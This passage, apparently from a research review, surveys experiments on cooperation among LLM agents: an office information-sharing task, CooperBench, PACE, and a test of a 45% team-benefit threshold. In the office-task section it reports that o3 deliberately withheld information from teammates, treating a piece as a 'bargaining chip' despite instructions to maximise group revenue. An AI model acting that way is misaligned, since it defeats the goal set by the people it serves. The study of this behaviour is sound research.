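*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) did this with an office task in which agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of one model hold 100 pieces of information between them, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks to complete, and each task requires four particular pieces. In each of 20 rounds, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A public directory shows who holds what, and an agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy.

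A finished task earns $10,000 of imaginary revenue for the agent that submits it. Sending a piece neither earns nor costs the sender anything, but the instructions tell every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole group. The agents therefore have a common payoff only because of the instructions, since an agent that cared only about its own revenue would have no reason to help or to refuse. The best policy is simple. An agent asks for everything it needs, sends whatever others ask for, and submits each task as soon as it is ready. A program that follows this policy completes about 204 tasks.

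Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program sends all the requests, so a low score should mean the agents don't send what others ask for. In the other, the program answers every request truthfully, so a low score should mean the agents fail to ask for what they need or to submit finished tasks. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the 204.

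| Model | Ordinary runs | Automatic requests (tests cooperation) | Automatic replies (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Three OpenAI models (o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini) reached more than 90% with automatic replies but less than 20% when they had to answer requests themselves. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, shared information readily but was poor at asking for it and submitting tasks. GPT-4.1-mini did badly with or without automatic replies.

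In the last column, where automatic replies make the partner perfectly helpful, o3 scores higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro. In ordinary runs, however, o3 completes 17% of the possible tasks and Gemini-2.5-Pro completes 79%. Researchers who tested these models only with partners that always help would rank them in the wrong order.

Even moderate withholding greatly hurts performance in this task. When requests were automatic, o3 answered about 62% of those it received. Each piece has only one holder at the start, so if every request had a 62% chance of success, all four pieces would arrive at the first attempt in only about one task in seven.

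### How clean the separation is

The version with automatic requests does not completely isolate cooperation. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini scored much lower in it than in ordinary runs, even though the program did part of the work for them. If their only problem were reluctance to share, automatic requests should not have lowered their scores.

When requests were automatic, o3-mini still answered 77% of them, but it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it held all four pieces, compared with 95% in ordinary runs. This suggests that it was also failing at its own work, which is different from refusing to help. The number of messages may have overwhelmed it, since the team exchanged roughly 800 instead of 450.

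Yadav and colleagues also searched 8,807 private notes that the agents had written before acting, looking for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting their own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39% of o3's notes, one of which called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", but in none of the notes by Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. A model's notes may not reveal why it acts as it does, but these support the conclusion that o3 withheld information deliberately. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5-mini, which used such phrases in 8% of its notes, and almost absent for o3-mini, which used them in 0.1%. For o3-mini, trouble handling the messages seems at least as likely an explanation as unwillingness to share.

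### Whether capability predicted cooperation

Yadav and colleagues measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. The correlation between these ratings and the scores in ordinary runs was 0.16, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, and note that o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as the more capable o3.

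With only eight models, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8, which is too wide a range to support a general conclusion. The scores in ordinary runs also mix competence with cooperation, which the experiment was meant to separate. The two automated versions allow a more direct comparison. Their competence and cooperation scores correlate at about −0.17 across the eight models, so models that were better at their own part of the work were not noticeably more helpful. This estimate is just as uncertain. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

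### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three small changes to the ordinary task. The first added the best policy to the instructions as three short steps. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. The third hid from each agent the other agents' revenue, the public system messages and its own earlier notes, in case comparison with the others was making the agents competitive. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

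| Model | No change | Explicit steps | Payment for sharing | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

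Payment nearly tripled o3's output, which fits the diagnosis that it could do the work but held information back, but it still completed less than half of the possible tasks. Yadav and colleagues expected explicit steps to help mainly the models that lacked competence, yet these steps doubled the output of GPT-5-mini, which the researchers had diagnosed as uncooperative. One of the three steps is to send information to agents who ask for it, so the instructions address both lack of skill and failure to cooperate. A successful remedy reveals the cause of a failure only if it acts on one cause and not the other.

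Hiding information more than doubled the output of GPT-4.1-mini, though from a very low level. Claude Sonnet 4 completed fewer tasks, perhaps because it had been using the hidden information to coordinate. But its results varied too much between runs to be sure the drop was real.

### The same work alone and in pairs

A simpler way to check competence is to give one agent the whole job. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task involves adding two new features to the same program. In the paired condition, two agents each receive the description of one feature and work on separate copies of the program, and they can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent writes both features.

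The features are compatible, but they usually affect the same parts of the program. In 77% of the tasks, the researchers' reference solutions would conflict if merged as written. Two good programmers could therefore both succeed, but only if each knew roughly what the other was changing.

Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the programming tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent doing both jobs. Across all five models tested, the average drop was 30%. Agents working alone could evidently write many of the required features, so a lack of programming skill doesn't explain the difference. One weaker model, from the Qwen family, did badly both alone and in pairs. Its success rate dropped only slightly in pairs because it was already low, so the small drop isn't evidence of good teamwork.

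The drop was largest for tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the models failed a task when working alone, so part of this pattern follows from the measure. Pairs can't do much worse than a single agent on tasks where it nearly always fails. On the easiest tasks, agents may have enough skill left over to repair a clash.

Khatua and colleagues contrast these results with human teams, where they say adding people usually raises productivity. They present this as a general expectation, not a benchmark score that the 25% can be judged against. Human teams also often benefit by finishing sooner, which a success rate doesn't measure.

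The paper names three causes of failure. Agents sent vague, late or inaccurate messages, and sometimes ignored direct questions. They broke promises about what they would change. They also held false beliefs about what their partner had seen or planned, and overwrote the partner's work because they believed the changes would merge cleanly. This last cause is a failure of partner modelling in the sense used here. Being able to send messages reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. The agents apparently learned enough from the messages to avoid editing the same lines, but not enough to write compatible code.

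A solo agent knows both features and works on a single copy of the program, while each member of a pair knows only one feature and can't see the other's changes. The drop in performance from solo agent to pair therefore includes the effect of dividing the information as well as any failure to make good use of messages, and some of it might remain even for excellent partners.

### Dividing the evidence

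*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gave five agents the same job but divided the information among them. The agents had to choose the best of four candidates from their scores on ten criteria. All five agents saw four of the criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. The other six favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. To find the right answer, the agents had to tell one another what they knew.

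The experiment used copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One copy that saw all ten criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time. When five copies with divided evidence debated for three rounds, they were right only 18.2% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Since the model could solve the problem when it had all the evidence, the group must have failed at sharing the evidence or combining it.

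Both seem to have gone wrong. Every agent mentioned all the private criteria it had seen in only 6% of the problems. The debate also discouraged agents from changing their minds. An agent that had chosen the wrong candidate and saw that its four partners had done the same abandoned that choice only 4% of the time. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the partners' messages with messages about unrelated problems, agents in that position abandoned it 63% of the time, and overall accuracy rose to 24.8%. That is still no better than guessing, so the irrelevant messages stopped the agents from confirming one another's mistake but didn't help them reason.

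### High scores without much cooperation

The opposite error is to treat a high score as proof of cooperation. The office task makes this error unlikely. If each agent starts with ten pieces, the chance that it already holds all four pieces for a given task is about one in 19,000, so agents need help with nearly every task at first. But in many kitchens a cook can make soup alone, so a team can score well with little of the interdependence that *Who is Helping Whom?* measured.

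Researchers can measure reliance from the record of a game by counting how often one cook's action enables a later action by the other. Suppose two teams each deliver ten soups. In the first, each cook works at a separate pot and never touches anything the other has handled. In the second, one cook puts three onions on a counter for every soup, and the other picks them up, cooks them and serves the soup. Both teams score 200 points, but the first has no hand-offs and the second has 30.

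Researchers should count only hand-offs that contribute to a soup, because a cook who picks up an onion from the counter and puts it straight back has not helped anyone. They should also compare how much teammates rely on each other with how much the best teams do in the same kitchen, because the best amount of reliance depends on the layout. In an open kitchen, the best plan may be for each cook to use a separate pot, while in Forced Coordination every successful team must hand things over. A team that scores well with far less reliance than the best teams has probably succeeded through the skill of one or both of its members.

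### The 45% threshold

If strong agents can do most tasks alone, adding teammates may bring them little. The best-known evidence for this comes from Kim and colleagues (2026), who compared single agents with four kinds of team. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports that the study covered 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with nine models and six sets of tasks. The single agent's score was the strongest predictor of what a team would add. Teams helped when the single agent scored below about 45% and hurt when it scored above that.

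Kim and colleagues estimated the threshold with a regression that predicted each system's score. In standardised units, the coefficient for the number of agents was 0.040, and the coefficient for its interaction with the single agent's score was −0.236. If z is the distance of the single agent's score above the average, in standard deviations, then adding agents stops helping when

0.040 − 0.236z = 0

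which gives z = 0.17. Converted back to ordinary units, that is a score of about 45%.

The rule then correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 new combinations of model and task set. But each combination had only 20 tasks, so the measured gains were uncertain by about 20 points. The test also used the best of the four team designs each time, which favours teams. The interaction was no longer statistically significant after a correction for similarities among results from the same group. As Yang and Shi note, Kim and colleagues offered the threshold as a practical guide for choosing a design, not as a general law.

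### How arithmetic can produce a threshold

*PACE* gives several reasons to doubt that the threshold is a fact about strong models. One is the ceiling effect, which would shrink gains as models improve even if teammates were equally useful to all of them.

But a ceiling can only shrink a gain towards zero. It can't make the team worse than the single agent, so a loss above 45% needs another explanation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model in which teammates sometimes correct a wrong answer and sometimes talk an agent out of a right one. If these happen with fixed probabilities a and b, and the agent is right with probability p, one round of discussion changes its accuracy by

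a(1 − p) − bp

Discussion leaves accuracy unchanged when p = a/(a + b). Suppose discussion corrects 18% of wrong answers and spoils 22% of right ones. An agent at 20% accuracy gains 10 points, an agent at 45% gains nothing, and an agent at 80% loses 14 points. The agents influence one another in the same way at every level, and the strong agent loses only because it has more right answers to spoil.

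The values 18% and 22% were chosen here to give a threshold of 45%, so they are not evidence that real teams work this way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi says the same of his own calculation. He also found no clear break at any level of single-agent accuracy in the results he collected from published studies.

The direction of an average effect can depend on the scale. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi took results for one kind of team from Kim and colleagues' data on fixing real software bugs. Across nine models, the team scored 1.7 percentage points lower on average than the single agent. On the log-odds scale, which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, the team did slightly better on average. Most of the difference between the two scales was due to one weak model, which improved from 5% alone to 35% in a team.

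Yang and Shi identify another problem with plotting the gain from a team against the single agent's own score. If the single agent gets lucky, its score is too high and the gain is too low, so chance alone makes the line slope downwards. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and each measured score comes from 20 tasks. At a success rate near 50%, luck adds an error with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The line would then fall by about 0.17 points for every extra point of single-agent score, even if the true gain were the same for every model. This flaw doesn't directly affect Kim and colleagues' regression, which predicted scores rather than gains, but it could mislead anyone who checks the rule by simply plotting gains against single-agent scores. Yang and Shi avoided it by measuring a model's capability on different tasks from those used to measure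 the gain.

### Counting the computing

A team also makes more calls to the model than a single agent. Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 calls, and a single agent given 15 attempts might do as well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared results from nine published studies to find out how often this matters. In 123 cases, a team beat a single attempt by one agent and the study also reported the result of combining several independent attempts. In 53 of those cases, the team did no better than the combined attempts.

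For example, in one of the nine studies, Choi and colleagues (2025), a single agent was right 67.0% of the time and five debating agents were right 71.5% of the time, averaged over 14 combinations of model and task set. But a simple vote among the five agents before they exchanged any messages was right 74.7% of the time. The improvement over a single agent came from having several attempts, and the discussion reduced that improvement.

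The nine studies are not a representative sample. Six were designed as sceptical tests of claims about teams, and one supplied 180 of the 516 team configurations. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment on difficult multiple-choice questions, debate scored 56.7% and a vote with the same amount of text scored 58.1%, too close to tell apart.

This criticism applies only partly to the 45% threshold, because Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of steps. But according to Yang and Shi, a single agent took about 7 turns on average, while one of the team designs took about 28. Extra computing should usually help a team, so it could explain some of the gains below the threshold but is much less likely to explain the losses above it.

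### A test with simulated customers

Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Another language model played the customer. Either a single agent or a team of three copies of the same model handled each conversation. In the team, one copy planned and spoke to the customer, one used the company's database, and one advised on company policy. The team's text limit was four times what the single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation.

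The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that met the researchers' basic technical checks, and about the same in the other. The table lists the three combinations in which the single agent scored below 45%, followed by the one with the largest loss.

| Model and company | Single agent | Team | Change | Change with no limit on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
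| GPT-5-nano, telephone | 33% | 19% | −13 points | −10 points |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, telephone | 34% | 12% | −22 points | +1 point |
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 43% | 45% | +3 points | +1 point |
| Gemini-3-flash, telephone | 91% | 11% | −81 points | not tested |

The rule predicts that teams will help in the first two rows, where the single agent was clearly below 45%, but the teams did worse in both. The third row is too close to the threshold to be strong evidence. In ten other combinations, the single agent was clearly above 45% and the team did worse, as the rule predicts. But always predicting that the single agent would do better would also have been right in those ten.

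One result supports the rule. When Yang and Shi used a different model to play the airline's customer, the single GPT-5-nano agent scored 37% and the team scored 10 points higher. This was the study's only clear gain, and the study made so many comparisons that this one could be due to chance. Yang and Shi also could not tell whether losses grew with capability, because results differed so much between companies.

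The team's poor scores are ambiguous. About a third of its conversations ended because it reached its text limit, and these accounted for 74% of the average loss. The planning agent could not see the descriptions of the database tools, so it sometimes ordered actions that didn't exist. Before the study, Yang and Shi set a target that at least 90% of its orders to change the database would be carried out exactly as written, but only 25% were. A correction raised this to 72% in a small trial, but they did not repeat the full experiment. Their results are good evidence against this team, but a better-organised one might do better.

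A low single-agent score can come from a weak model or a hard task, and a rule based on that score treats the two alike. In this test, the two models that scored about a third with the telephone company did much better with the other two companies, where Gemini-3.1-flash-lite averaged 78% and GPT-5-nano averaged 55%.

### Adding a partner and understanding one

These experiments compare one agent with several. A test of partner modelling instead keeps the number of agents fixed and changes only how the ego agent uses information about its partner. The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose a strong agent scores 80 alone, 65 with a partner it ignores, and 75 with the same partner when it models that partner. Adding the partner lowers the score either way, but modelling raises it by 10 points. A weak agent might score 30 alone and 50 with a partner, whether or not it models the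 partner, so adding the partner raises its score by 20 points and modelling has no effect.

The 45% threshold therefore supports the worry about near-optimal agents only by analogy. In both cases, a strong agent may have little left to gain. But if misunderstandings cause a strong agent to lose points when it joins a team, that agent may gain the most from understanding its partners. The three-factor design could test this, and automating one side of the exchange would help show whether any gain came from better work or better help.
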